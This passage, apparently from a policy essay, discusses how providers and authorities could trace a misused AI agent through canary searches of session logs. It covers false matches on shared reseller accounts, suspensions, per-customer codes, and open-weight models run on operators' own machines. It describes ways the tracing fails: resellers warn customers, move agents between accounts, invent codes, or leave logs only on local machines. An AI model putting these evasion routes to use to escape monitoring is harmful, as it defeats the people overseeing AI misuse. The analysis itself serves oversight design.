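A canary search has a similar problem when many customers share one account. Suppose a reseller's account has 500 of the 10,000 sessions in the search. At the looser setting, about seven or eight of those sessions would match by chance, so the account would almost certainly be on the list even if none of the reseller's customers had done anything wrong. At the stricter setting, it would still have about a 63% chance of appearing. Repeating the search would not clear the account, because one that large would often match again.

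The provider can compare individual sessions and may well find the one in which the model was selling fake tickets, but it would still need the reseller to name the customer.

Chocron and colleagues treat companies such as OpenRouter, which serve other firms' models, as providers in their own right. The authority could send such a company the same canaries and time window, and the company could search its customers' sessions. This should work well if the company keeps suitable logs and agrees to take part. An unofficial reseller may do neither. The protocol also depends on keeping the request secret from the operator, and a reseller might warn its customer or be the operator itself.

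If the reseller refuses, the provider can suspend its account. That also cuts off every innocent customer who shares the account, and a reseller with several accounts can move the agent to another one.

Providers could prepare for this by requiring resellers to attach a stable code for each customer to every request. The reseller would keep the names, and the provider would see only the codes, much as the Chinese system divides its information between two agencies. The provider could then suspend one customer without cutting off the others, and a court could ask the reseller for the name behind a single code. Established gateways might accept this requirement, but sellers who already break the provider's rules by reselling access would probably ignore it or invent the codes.

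Chocron and colleagues exclude operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers. An agent run this way may still read the canary, but the only record that it did so is on the operator's machine. Investigators would have to find that machine by following network addresses, payments and stolen passwords.
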